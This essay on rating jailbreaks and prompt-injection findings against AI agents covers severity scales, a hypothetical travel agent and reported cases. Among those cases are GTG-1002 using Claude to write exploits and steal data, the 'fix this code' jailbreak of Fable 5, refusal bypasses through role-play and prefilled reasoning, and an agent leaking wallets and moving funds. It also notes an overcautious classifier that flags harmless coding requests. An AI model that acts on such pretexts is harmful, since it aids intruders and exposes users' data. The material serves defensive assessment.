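The payment software let the agent refund $600, but this shows only what the agent's account could do. Whether the refund was authorized depends on P_u, the set of actions the company permits for this customer. The system prompt is some evidence of what P_u contains, but the rules for human staff are often better evidence. If support staff need a supervisor's login to refund more than $100, the line in the prompt restates a real limit that the company forgot to build into the tool. In that case, the customer has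 obtained something that only a supervisor can grant, much as Tenable did when it cut the price of a trip to $0. I would call that unauthorized access because the customer caused a change to the company's financial records without having the right to make it.

But if staff may refund whatever seems reasonable, and the company gave the agent a lower limit out of caution, then the customer has persuaded the agent to be more generous than its instructions allow. The company has made a bad deal, but nobody has exceeded a permission.

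The refund case is harder to place than the rule about discussing a booking only with the customer who made it, though that rule may also exist only in the prompt. The traveller on booking 4022 has an interest in keeping a passport number private, whatever the company wrote in its prompt. The refund involves only the company's own money, which it can give away as it likes. If the company set no limit outside the prompt, it is hard to say that the customer broke one. An outside researcher usually can't see the staff rules, so a sensible report would call this a bypassed instruction and let the company say whether the instruction reflected a real limit.

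Whether the customer did anything wrong is a separate matter. Inventing a manager's approval may be fraud even if staff had complete discretion. A customer who simply asked for $600 and got it has done nothing dishonest, even if the company failed to enforce a strict limit.

The company can settle the matter for the future by making the refund tool reject any amount over $100 unless a staff member logs in. A persuasive customer could then get the agent to promise $600, but the agent couldn't pay it. The company might still have to argue about whether it must honour the promise.

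Customers sometimes get an agent to recite its system prompt, including any refund limit. Anthropic doesn't consider such leaks from Claude a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its own system prompts. A leak may do more harm to a deployer. Reading a database password that someone has put in the prompt is unauthorized access, while a leak of only the refund limit mostly helps later customers negotiate refunds.

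### Unrelated work at the deployer's expense

Another customer gets the travel agent to do programming homework. The system prompt says to discuss only travel, but the customer gets around this by describing each exercise as part of a trip-planning app. Vendors willingly provide programming help, and the customer sees nobody else's data, so the only consequence is that the travel company pays for the extra usage.

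The company's bill depends on how much the customer requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, the word fragments vendors use to measure text. At that price, a 2,000-token program costs the company ten cents, plus a smaller charge for the text the model reads. If the customer's script requested one such program every second, the output alone would cost $8,640 a day.

In most cases this is neither forbidden help nor unauthorized access, so it belongs in the same cell of the earlier table as the rude limerick. A vendor would hardly count it as a finding. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability is informational.

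The customer who ignores the travel company's rule differs from an intruder who mines cryptocurrency on a company's server, although both cost the company only money. Security teams rightly treat the mining as a break-in, because the intruder had no right to use the server for anything. The travel company invited the customer to use the chat window, and the rule that the customer ignored limits the topic of conversation for everyone.

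The case changes if the customer has to get past a per-person limit enforced by software. Suppose the company allows each customer twenty messages a day, and someone opens 500 false accounts to avoid the limit. The company could reasonably call that unauthorized use of its system. If someone finds the company's vendor key and uses it to send requests directly to the model, that is credential theft, and the company needs to cancel the key. Besides adding to the company's bill, very heavy use could also exhaust its quota, causing an outage that prevents other customers from changing their flights.

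If a customer asks the agent for help with ordinary homework, a spending limit on each conversation is probably enough. If the customer asks for ransomware, the report should focus on the ransomware, because who paid for the tokens hardly matters.

### Splitting a mixed attack into steps

When an attack involves several gains, an analyst can list the events in order and start a new entry each time the attacker gains something that a different party would have had to permit. Whether help was forbidden depends on the vendor's policy, and whether access was unauthorized depends on the permissions set by whoever owns the system or data. Each entry also needs its own evidence. Dividing a long intrusion further helps where the response differs, as in this table of a successful GTG-1002 attack.

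| Step | Gain | Who could have permitted it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators pose as security testers | None yet | Nobody needed to | Anthropic examines how the pretext worked |
| Claude finds a flaw and writes an exploit | Forbidden help | Anthropic | Anthropic bans the accounts and improves its classifiers |
| Claude uses the exploit to enter the network | Unauthorized access, with more forbidden help | The target for entry, Anthropic for the help | The target removes the intruder and repairs the flaw |
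| Claude opens a database with stolen passwords | Unauthorized access, with more forbidden help | The target for entry, Anthropic for the help | The target changes the passwords and looks for backdoor accounts |
| Claude copies out the data | Unauthorized access, with more forbidden help | The target for the data, Anthropic for the help | The target works out what the group took and whom to warn |

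The entry for the stolen passwords is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense if those passwords belonged to more powerful accounts. Under Brodt and colleagues' scheme, the term also covers the opening role-play, which took place several steps earlier and on a different company's system. Anthropic did not confirm an intrusion at most of the 30 targets, so on the available evidence the lists for those targets would stop before any access.

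Splitting attacks up like this creates a serious problem if an analyst judges each step in isolation. GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards by giving the model jobs that each looked harmless on their own, and the analyst would make the same mistake as the model. For example, Anthropic classes scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk, and a report that contained only the scan might not deserve much attention. The same scan looks much more serious if the next entry is an exploit for the server it found.

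The analyst should split the attack into steps to decide whose rule applies to each, but use everything known about the attack to decide whether someone broke that rule. The entries should stay together under one incident number, with a note of which step made the next one possible, because several modest flaws can be serious in combination. Anthropic's draft scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it combines with other unfixed findings to create a materially worse risk.

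The case of the thief with the Mythos login would start with two entries. The stolen account is unauthorized access, which the security firm and Anthropic can deal with by cancelling the login. The exploit is forbidden help. If the thief then uses the exploit to break into an airline, that break-in gets a third entry, and someone should warn the airline immediately, even if nobody yet knows how the thief got the login.

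## Rating a jailbreak that unlocks forbidden help

Suppose a researcher reports that the travel agent refused three times to write ransomware, then wrote it after some role-play. The vendor has to decide whether its engineers should drop their other work tonight or look at the report next week. Criminals already trade in ransomware, so a customer who gets a copy from the agent may be no more dangerous than before, even though the file may look alarming.

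### What the attacker could have done anyway

To rate forbidden help, an assessor compares what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what the same attacker could have done without it. Researchers call the difference uplift. For one attacker, one task and a fixed budget of time and money, it is

uplift = P(success with the jailbroken model and other tools) − P(success with other tools alone)

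Suppose the task is to break into a particular company's mail server within a week. To use invented numbers, a professional who would succeed 80% of the time without the model and 82% with it gets an uplift of 2 percentage points. A beginner who goes from 1% to 30% gets 29 points from the same output. Uplift also depends on the time limit. If another professional would normally need a month, a model that does the job in a week gives a large uplift on the one-week task and almost none on the one-month task.

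The second probability is the hard one to estimate. An experimenter could measure it by giving one group of people the jailbroken model and another group only ordinary tools. Someone who has to judge a report within days can't do that, and will usually check whether scanners and weaker models produce the same output. The answer also depends on which tools count as ordinary. They might include only free software, or also services that criminals sell, or even another vendor's jailbroken model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

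Some jailbreak scores have no baseline at all. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses this formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors affected, BM the share of models, RT the share of subjects to which a user can adapt the technique, and FD the average fidelity of the outputs. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The score is a reasonable measure of how thoroughly a technique defeats safeguards across the industry. But a technique that got every model to reproduce an exploit perfectly, on every subject tested, would score 10 even if the exploit were already in textbooks.

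### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic built its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) around uplift. It published an early draft in July 2026 and is developing the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest cyber models for defensive work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it expects to keep receiving reports of them and needs a way to sort them. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

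The scale covers only cyberattacks and has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

**Capability gain** measures uplift. The assessor compares the output with what attackers already have, including scanners, public exploit frameworks, fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks) and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists 200 suspected flaws and only four are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the four.

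The draft puts most weight on help that is useful to experts "and not only novices". By that test, the professional's 2 points may matter more than the beginner's 29. One argument for this is that an expert with a slightly better tool can attack targets that no beginner will reach. But beginners far outnumber experts, and a large number of competent beginners could do a lot of damage to small businesses. The draft partly accounts for this. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs.

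**Breadth** is the number of targets, tasks or kinds of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique lets an attacker repeat an attack at scale and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. If a jailbreak unlocks only exploit writing, the attacker still has to get around the safeguards against stealing passwords and copying out data, or do that work without the AI's help.

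The universal jailbreak is at the far end of this axis. Anthropic distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour, and a minor one, which unblocks only requests that the classifiers were blocking out of caution. It is still unsettled how much of a class of tasks a technique must unlock to count as universal. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* requires it to work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries, which is open to interpretation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners are looking for a standard definition. Until they have one, a report that claims a universal jailbreak should list the tasks the researcher tried and how many of them the jailbreak unlocked.

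**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A jailbreak that works with one prompt on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. A technique that is very useful to expert hackers can still score low if few of them have the skill with language models to make it work.

**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0. Unlike scores on the other axes, this score can rise overnight if somebody posts the prompt.

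Call the four scores g, b, w and d, in the order above. The rule for combining them is then

- if g = 0, the level is CJS-0 and scoring stops
- if g > 0, the level is at least f(g + b + w + d)

where f is the table that turns the total into a level. The total is only a floor. Assessors may raise the level above it but may never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output serious enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Another is that no repair is available soon, because the jailbreak exploits something basic about how the model works. Combination with other unfixed findings, which came up earlier with mixed attacks, is a third.

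Adding the scores lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. A technique with a small gain that anybody can find and use may get the same total as one with a large gain that only a few people could operate, though a government would probably worry more about the second. The power to raise a level partly addresses this, but it doesn't help when a high total overstates the danger of a well-known trick with a small gain.

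Version 1.0 of the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, published in November 2026, seems to address that problem. It also has four components but scores each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as a model without safeguards could manage |
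| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesigning the technique |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A beginner can launch an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Very expensive, or requires privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

According to Tom's Hardware, the capability-gain score acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which presumably stops an easy, well-known technique with little gain from reaching the critical level. The top score for gain is awkward to apply to weak models, because a fully jailbroken weak model performs as well as the same model without safeguards but may offer an attacker nothing new. The Forum presumably means the top score for models that already outperform existing tools.

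Tom's Hardware calls the Forum's scale and Anthropic's draft strikingly similar but found no confirmation that one grew out of the other. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum aims to create a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime. It also stresses that a jailbreak rated 0 isn't necessarily harmless. Such a jailbreak should go through the platform's usual policies and ordinary security ratings instead.

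### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, logging software that many Java programs use. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and has it find Log4Shell, first in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and then today.

For the 2021 version, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw, so the gain is well above zero and the assessor goes on to the other axes. If the technique works only on this one flaw, its breadth is 0, which holds the total down. But the assessor could still raise the level, because Log4Shell in 2021 was a new critical flaw in widely used software, which is Anthropic's first reason for doing so.

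Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the technique is widely available online and works on the first try. The rating depends on the tools available in each year, since the model did the same thing in both.

The zero applies to finding Log4Shell, and it can't be extended to the technique as a whole until someone has tried the technique on something harder. A prompt that gets a model to find Log4Shell today might also get it to find a flaw that no scanner knows about. The zero also doesn't measure harm to victims. If the travel company still runs an old copy of Log4j and a jailbroken agent breaks in through it, the company has still been broken into, however little the model added to the attacker's abilities.

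### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic published the draft, its strongest public model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a jailbreak report. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the month before the release, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on their safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon found that they could get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software that it should have declined to examine. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The technique was apparently very simple. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the researchers presented a security-testing exercise as a repair job, reportedly with the prompt "fix this code".

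The US government learned of the report, and on Friday 12 June it put both models under export controls. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched the models off for everyone.

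The government cited national security, and any more detailed account of its reasoning comes from outsiders. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the security writer Chris Hughes interprets the concern as being that a jailbreak could put offensive cyber capabilities in the wrong hands. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so officials may have seen any hole in Fable's safeguards as a possible route to Mythos. Techzine notes that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours, which would help explain that fear.

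ITPro reports that Anthropic disagreed with the decision and called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers were blocking as a precaution, and no capability unique to Mythos.

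If that is right, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic published afterwards. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because two of its main products were offline. Its post names the models but not the prompts, the number of attempts or the rate of false findings, so an outsider can't tell whether Haiku produced the demonstration every time or once in fifty tries. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show what the same prompt would have got from Fable on harder code. Anthropic may have checked this, since it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

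Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic on the narrow question. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most and thought the government had overreacted, though it admitted knowing few of the specifics. Hughes also cites Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who said on a podcast that she had reviewed parts of the report and apparently took a similar view. The AI Frontiers article, co-written by a professional jailbreak tester, is more wary of narrow jailbreaks in general and considers them dangerous when they target high-risk fields, but this is compatible with thinking that this one was harmless.

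Anthropic fixed the vulnerability anyway, with the classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Hughes writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that in its post.

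The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* led with this drawback in its coverage of the model's return. When Hughes asked Fable for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifiers switched him to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own test showed that Opus 4.8 can find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. So the new classifier may have kept Fable from doing something that Opus 4.8 can do, while inconveniencing programmers. It makes more sense as a way to reassure the government, or as a precaution in case the technique would have worked on harder code.

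On 26 June the government allowed access to Mythos 5 again for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made significant progress and that the company had committed to working on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In Techzine's view, the affair had also alarmed OpenAI, which held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models and released them in stages.

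An agreed scale might have changed the first few days, because Amazon, Anthropic and the officials could have compared Fable with weaker models before the order took effect, or at least known that they disagreed about this comparison. The government would still have had to make the political decision of how much uplift is too much.

### What a success rate leaves out

Most published jailbreak tests report how often a technique works. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, announced one of the larger comparisons in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons,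 as well as cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

Random search found 63 of the jailbreaks on Grok and 18 of those on Gemini, and expert-guided attacks found the rest. The zeros mean only that this search found no jailbreaks. AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and FAR.AI describes its test as a floor that uses known techniques.

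The cost column is useful for a rating because it shows how easily a jailbreak can be discovered. A jailbreak that anyone could find for $58 is nearly public already. The counts are less useful because they only measure whether a model answered harmful requests. To finish an attack, an agent also has to use tools, recover from errors and keep going for many steps, and it can fail at any of these even after it stops refusing.

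Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic tested both stages on GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Telling the model to play a hostile autonomous agent got past its refusals 64% of the time, and writing the opening of its private reasoning worked 92% of the time. After Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 itself to remove its refusals, the model declined only 6% of harmful requests.

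In separate tests, Anthropic measured what the model could do. In an isolated environment, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs (12%), and Mythos did so in 56 of 410 (14%). On a harder internal test, which required seizing full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Two other downloadable models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0%.

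For uplift, the 4% result probably matters more than the 92% result, even though ranking by success rate would put the 92% first and the 4% last. The 92% shows that the model stopped refusing, perhaps to supply something that any search engine could have found. The 4% is a rate of success at a task where the other downloadable models failed every time. An attacker can also keep trying. If runs were independent, 50 runs at 4% would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. Real runs aren't independent, because the model will fail on some targets every time, but a low rate is much less reassuring when failed attempts take little effort and stay private.

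A success rate also doesn't show which tasks succeeded. Suppose a jailbroken agent completes 80 of 100 forbidden tasks. If ordinary scanners can do the same 80, there is almost no uplift. If they can do only 78 of them, the assessor should set the average aside and examine the other two closely. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that cyber evaluations lack systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. Help with a phase that attackers already find easy, such as scanning a website, changes little, while the same amount of help with the phase that usually stops them could determine whether the attack happens.

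*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that capability measurements alone miss much of what determines real-world risk. The easiest way to improve a jailbreak report is to repeat the test without the jailbreak. The researcher gives an ordinary scanner and a weaker public model the same tasks and number of attempts, then reports the results side by side.

### What the jailbroken agent can reach

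Hughes welcomes Anthropic's scale but objects that it leaves out the agent's surroundings. He argues that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. He wants ratings to account for the systems and data the model can reach, the actions it can take on its own, and the consequences in that deployment. He has seen the same problem with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. Many organisations decided what to fix first using its basic scores, which left out whether anyone was exploiting the flaw and whether an attacker could reach it.

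He is right about the gap, though part of what he wants belongs in a different rating. If a jailbroken travel agent can read every booking, the danger to those travellers is unauthorized access, and it would be the same even if the model were too weak to write malware. The CJS level doesn't measure that danger, so a CJS-0 shouldn't reassure the company.

But tools also matter when rating forbidden help. With a chat-only model, a customer who gets an exploit still has to find a computer, run the code and correct its errors. The travel agent can do all of this in its sandbox. Anthropic's ease-of-weaponization axis could reflect the difference, since scores on it rise when the model does more of the work. But a vendor that tests the technique in its own chat window may score it as if the user had to do the rest by hand. A report should state which tools the agent had when the jailbreak worked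 and whether the researcher saw it use them.

### Who sets the baseline

The companies whose models are being rated are also writing the scales. Hughes compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, which some do, and expects the same doubts about credibility. The Frontier Model Forum's version spreads the work over several companies, but they are all AI developers. Hughes would prefer that an independent group take over the work, ideally AIVSS, a project to score AI vulnerabilities at the security non-profit OWASP. He is a founding member of AIVSS and admits the bias. Anthropic is also represented there, so the move would reduce the vendors' influence but not eliminate it.

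On Anthropic's scale, a vendor's conflict of interest matters most when it scores the capability gain, because a zero ends the scoring before there is a total. That decision depends on which other tools the vendor chooses for comparison and how hard it tries to make them succeed. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic would have been the one to make it. Once an assessor has scored the axes, nobody can lower the total, so a vendor can't talk down an embarrassing result. A second, outside assessor with access to the prompts and the comparison runs would therefore help most with the capability-gain decision.

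There are good reasons to involve vendors. They have the logs, and they can run the model without safeguards to see what a jailbreak might eventually unlock. Outside researchers usually can't, and they have incentives of their own to present a finding as critical. Techzine fairly describes Anthropic as trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry, but Anthropic also asked critics to send corrections when it published its draft.

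The baseline changes over time, and the GLM-5.3 results suggest how fast. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. By the autumn, GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, was close behind Mythos at building exploits in Anthropic's own tests. A jailbreak that unlocked those abilities in Fable would have provided a large capability gain in June, but an assessor who used GLM-5.3 as the baseline today would have to score it much lower. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has been calling for regulation, so it has reasons to stress the danger, although Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reached a similar conclusion. The same article says that running the altered model at a usable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, so it may be out of reach for most attackers even though it is free to download. The assessor therefore has to decide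 which attackers the baseline is for.

A falling CJS level also doesn't necessarily mean that the capability has become less dangerous. If every attacker gets a better free tool, the levels of existing jailbreaks fall, correctly indicating that fixing any one of them would now achieve less, even though the danger to everyone has risen.

The worst case arises when the other tools are themselves jailbroken models. Suppose two vendors have equally capable models, and an attacker has a working jailbreak for each. Each vendor can rate the jailbreak of its own model zero because the attacker could use the other model instead. Neither vendor then has to fix anything, so the attacker keeps both jailbreaks. This is plausible when a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $58 to find. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole system depends heavily on the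 weakest models attackers can reach. The Frontier Model Forum's approach seems open to this problem, since Tom's Hardware includes models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that make a jailbreak's gain zero.

One remedy is to exclude from the baseline anything an attacker could get only by defeating another vendor's safeguards. Both jailbreaks would then keep their ratings until one of the vendors or a downloadable model made the capability openly available. But the ratings would overstate what an attacker gains in practice, because attackers switch between models. Assessors could record two figures, one against openly available tools and one against everything an attacker could realistically obtain. They could include a dated list of tools with each figure so that later readers can check whether it is still accurate.

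## Rating a jailbreak that gives unauthorized access

When the travel company's agent discloses the passport number on booking 4022, an assessor can rate the leak like any other breach, by working out what the attacker could read or change and how hard that was to do. The number was on the company's systems, the customer had no right to see it, and the traveller now has to worry about identity theft. The assessor doesn't need to estimate what the attacker could have done with a different model, because the leak would be just as serious even if a free model were as capable as Mythos 5.

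In its guidance on jailbreaks, Microsoft argues that a jailbreak is a technique and should have no severity of its own, because the severity depends on the consequences. It considers an incident limited if the model shows harmful text only to the user who asked for it, and more severe if the jailbreak can trigger automated actions or show content to other people.

*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), written for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, makes much the same distinction. If a shop's chatbot returns another customer's order, CVSS applies because the order was confidential. If the chatbot writes something hateful, CVSS has nothing to measure, so Intigriti uses a severity table that it draws up with each client. Barlow adds that a crude jailbreak with a serious result can be a more useful finding than an elegant one whose output the client doesn't care about.

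### An agent that passed its safety tests

A company that tests its agent only for harmful content can miss unauthorized access. *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of a financial assistant that the company had built for its own research. The assistant could check balances, query a database and withdraw funds.

Palo Alto first ran a library of standard attacks. None of the "safety-class" attacks worked, and the agent's risk score was 11 out of 100, which counts as low. Palo Alto then ran a scan that first identified the agent's tools and data, then aimed its attacks at them. The agent disclosed the wallet numbers, balances and transaction histories of three other users. In a separate attack, the agent reported moving $440,000 across 88 wallets, and the logs confirmed that it had changed balances. The risk score rose to 71, which counts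 as high.

Comparing the scores of 11 and 71 isn't fair, because the second scan had more information and could adapt its attempts. The standard library also did better than its score of 11 suggests, since it extracted the system prompt every time and about 20% of its prompt injections worked. Palo Alto sells the scanner that produced the higher score, and it built a target that was easy to attack. The target's content filter blocked only three keywords, and its database tool accepted queries word for word. Palo Alto describes the databases as live, but the agent was for research, so it is unclear whether the users were real people.

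None of this undermines the main finding, because one example is enough to support it. An agent stopped every safety-class attack but gave away other people's financial records, so a perfect score on harmful content is no evidence that customers' data is safe.

### Microsoft's two lists

Microsoft publishes the classification it uses to sort reports about its AI systems. Its ratings for prompt injection depend on what the attacker gains and on whether a victim has to do anything.

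| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
| The same | Something, such as clicking a link | Important |
| Influence the model's output, with no further effect | Not specified | None given |

A customer getting another traveller's booking, 4022, from the travel agent would be rated Critical, because the attack needs no action from that traveller. The hotel email with hidden instructions would probably be rated Important, because the agent reads it only when a customer asks for a summary. Microsoft uses the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the attack is.

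It rates some other leaks by how sensitive the data is. A trick that makes a model reveal what other users typed is Important if the text is confidential and Low if it is general or public. Extracting a system prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability, which is close to Anthropic's position on leaks of Claude's prompts.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a 2025 flaw that let an outsider's email extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It shows how much a rating can depend on the meaning of "interaction". According to McHugh, the attacker could get data from Copilot's current context, which is the material available to the model at that moment. The leak therefore didn't cover everything the employee could open, and what the attacker received presumably depended on what the employee had asked about.

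EchoLeak involved another user's data, so under the current table it is either Critical or Important. The employee had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, but didn't have to do anything with the email. Microsoft gives "zero click" as its example of no interaction, which fits EchoLeak and points to Critical. The number of refusals the attacker had to defeat and the quality of Copilot's writing wouldn't change that rating.

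Microsoft has a separate list of eleven categories of harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm and election misinformation. It uses this list only to decide whether a report is in scope for investigation, not to rate severity. One category, "Malicious Uses", is in effect the uplift test. It covers content or capabilities that "significantly reduce the effort, expertise, or resources" a harmful activity requires, particularly when the material isn't widely available. To decide whether the travel agent's ransomware is in scope, Microsoft has to compare it with what people can already get elsewhere, which it never has to do for the passport number.

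This list has no severity ratings, so no one can use it to choose between two findings that are both in scope. A scale like Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft could provide those ratings for cyberattacks.

### A CVSS score for booking 4022

Microsoft's table has few levels and rates reading someone's data and acting on their behalf as equally severe. CVSS separates the two. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) defines the current version, 4.0. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security response teams, owns the system.

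An analyst first fills in eleven base metrics. Five describe how an attacker exploits the flaw. The other six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability, with three for the vulnerable system and three for any "subsequent" systems the attack also affects. A calculator turns the values into a score from 0 to 10.

Suppose for now that the travel agent's database account can read every booking but can't edit any. A customer logs in, asks for booking 4022 and gets it. The agent and its bookings database count as one system here.

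| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The chat window is on a public website |
| Attack complexity | Low | A plain request works |
| Attack requirements | None | The agent is running normally, and the attack needs no special conditions |
| Privileges required | Low | The customer needs an ordinary account |
| User interaction | None | Neither the other traveller nor any staff member does anything |
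| Confidentiality | High | The agent will return any booking the customer names |
| Integrity | None | The agent can't change bookings |
| Availability | None | The booking system keeps working |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems | None | The attack doesn't spread |

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish these values, abbreviated as a vector. In the vector for this leak, AV:N stands for a network attack, PR:L for low privileges and VC:H for a high loss of confidentiality.

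The score is 7.1, at the bottom of the High band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9.

Analysts could disagree about several of the values. FIRST advises that needing a self-created account generally doesn't count as a privilege requirement if attackers can grant themselves privileges as part of the attack. If anyone can open a travel account and use the chat, an analyst might set "privileges required" to None, which raises the score to 8.7. If only people who have paid for a trip can use the chat, Low makes more sense.

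Attack complexity is the metric that a jailbreak might affect. Suppose the agent refuses a plain request but complies when the request is framed as role-play. If any customer can paste in the role-play prompt and it nearly always works, the rating should be closer to Low, because FIRST assigns Low where an attacker "can expect repeatable success". FIRST reserves High for attacks that have to get around a security measure. The agent's refusal could count as one, but FIRST's examples are protections built into a computer's memory and secrets that the attacker has to obtain separately for each target.

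Analysts must also assume that the attacker already knows all about the flaw. A prompt that took a researcher three months to find therefore gets the same base score as one that a customer found by accident. Anthropic's jailbreak scale, by contrast, gives points to jailbreaks that are easy to discover. CVSS has separate, optional "threat" metrics for whether a working exploit exists or attackers are already using it.

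The High rating for confidentiality also needs evidence. FIRST tells analysts to count only an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. If the researcher asked for three different bookings and got all three, High is reasonable. If the agent once mentioned part of a stranger's itinerary and nobody has been able to reproduce it, Low may be fairer, which would reduce the score to 5.3.

### The same agent with editing rights

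If the agent's account regains its right to edit bookings, a customer who can talk the agent into reading booking 4022 can probably also talk it into moving that traveller's flight. Only the integrity metric changes. The introduction to CVSS by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, defines the loss of integrity as low if the attacker can make limited changes, and complete if the attacker can modify any information in the vulnerable component. The travel agent can edit every booking, so the value is High. If its tool could change only meal preferences, the value would be Low.

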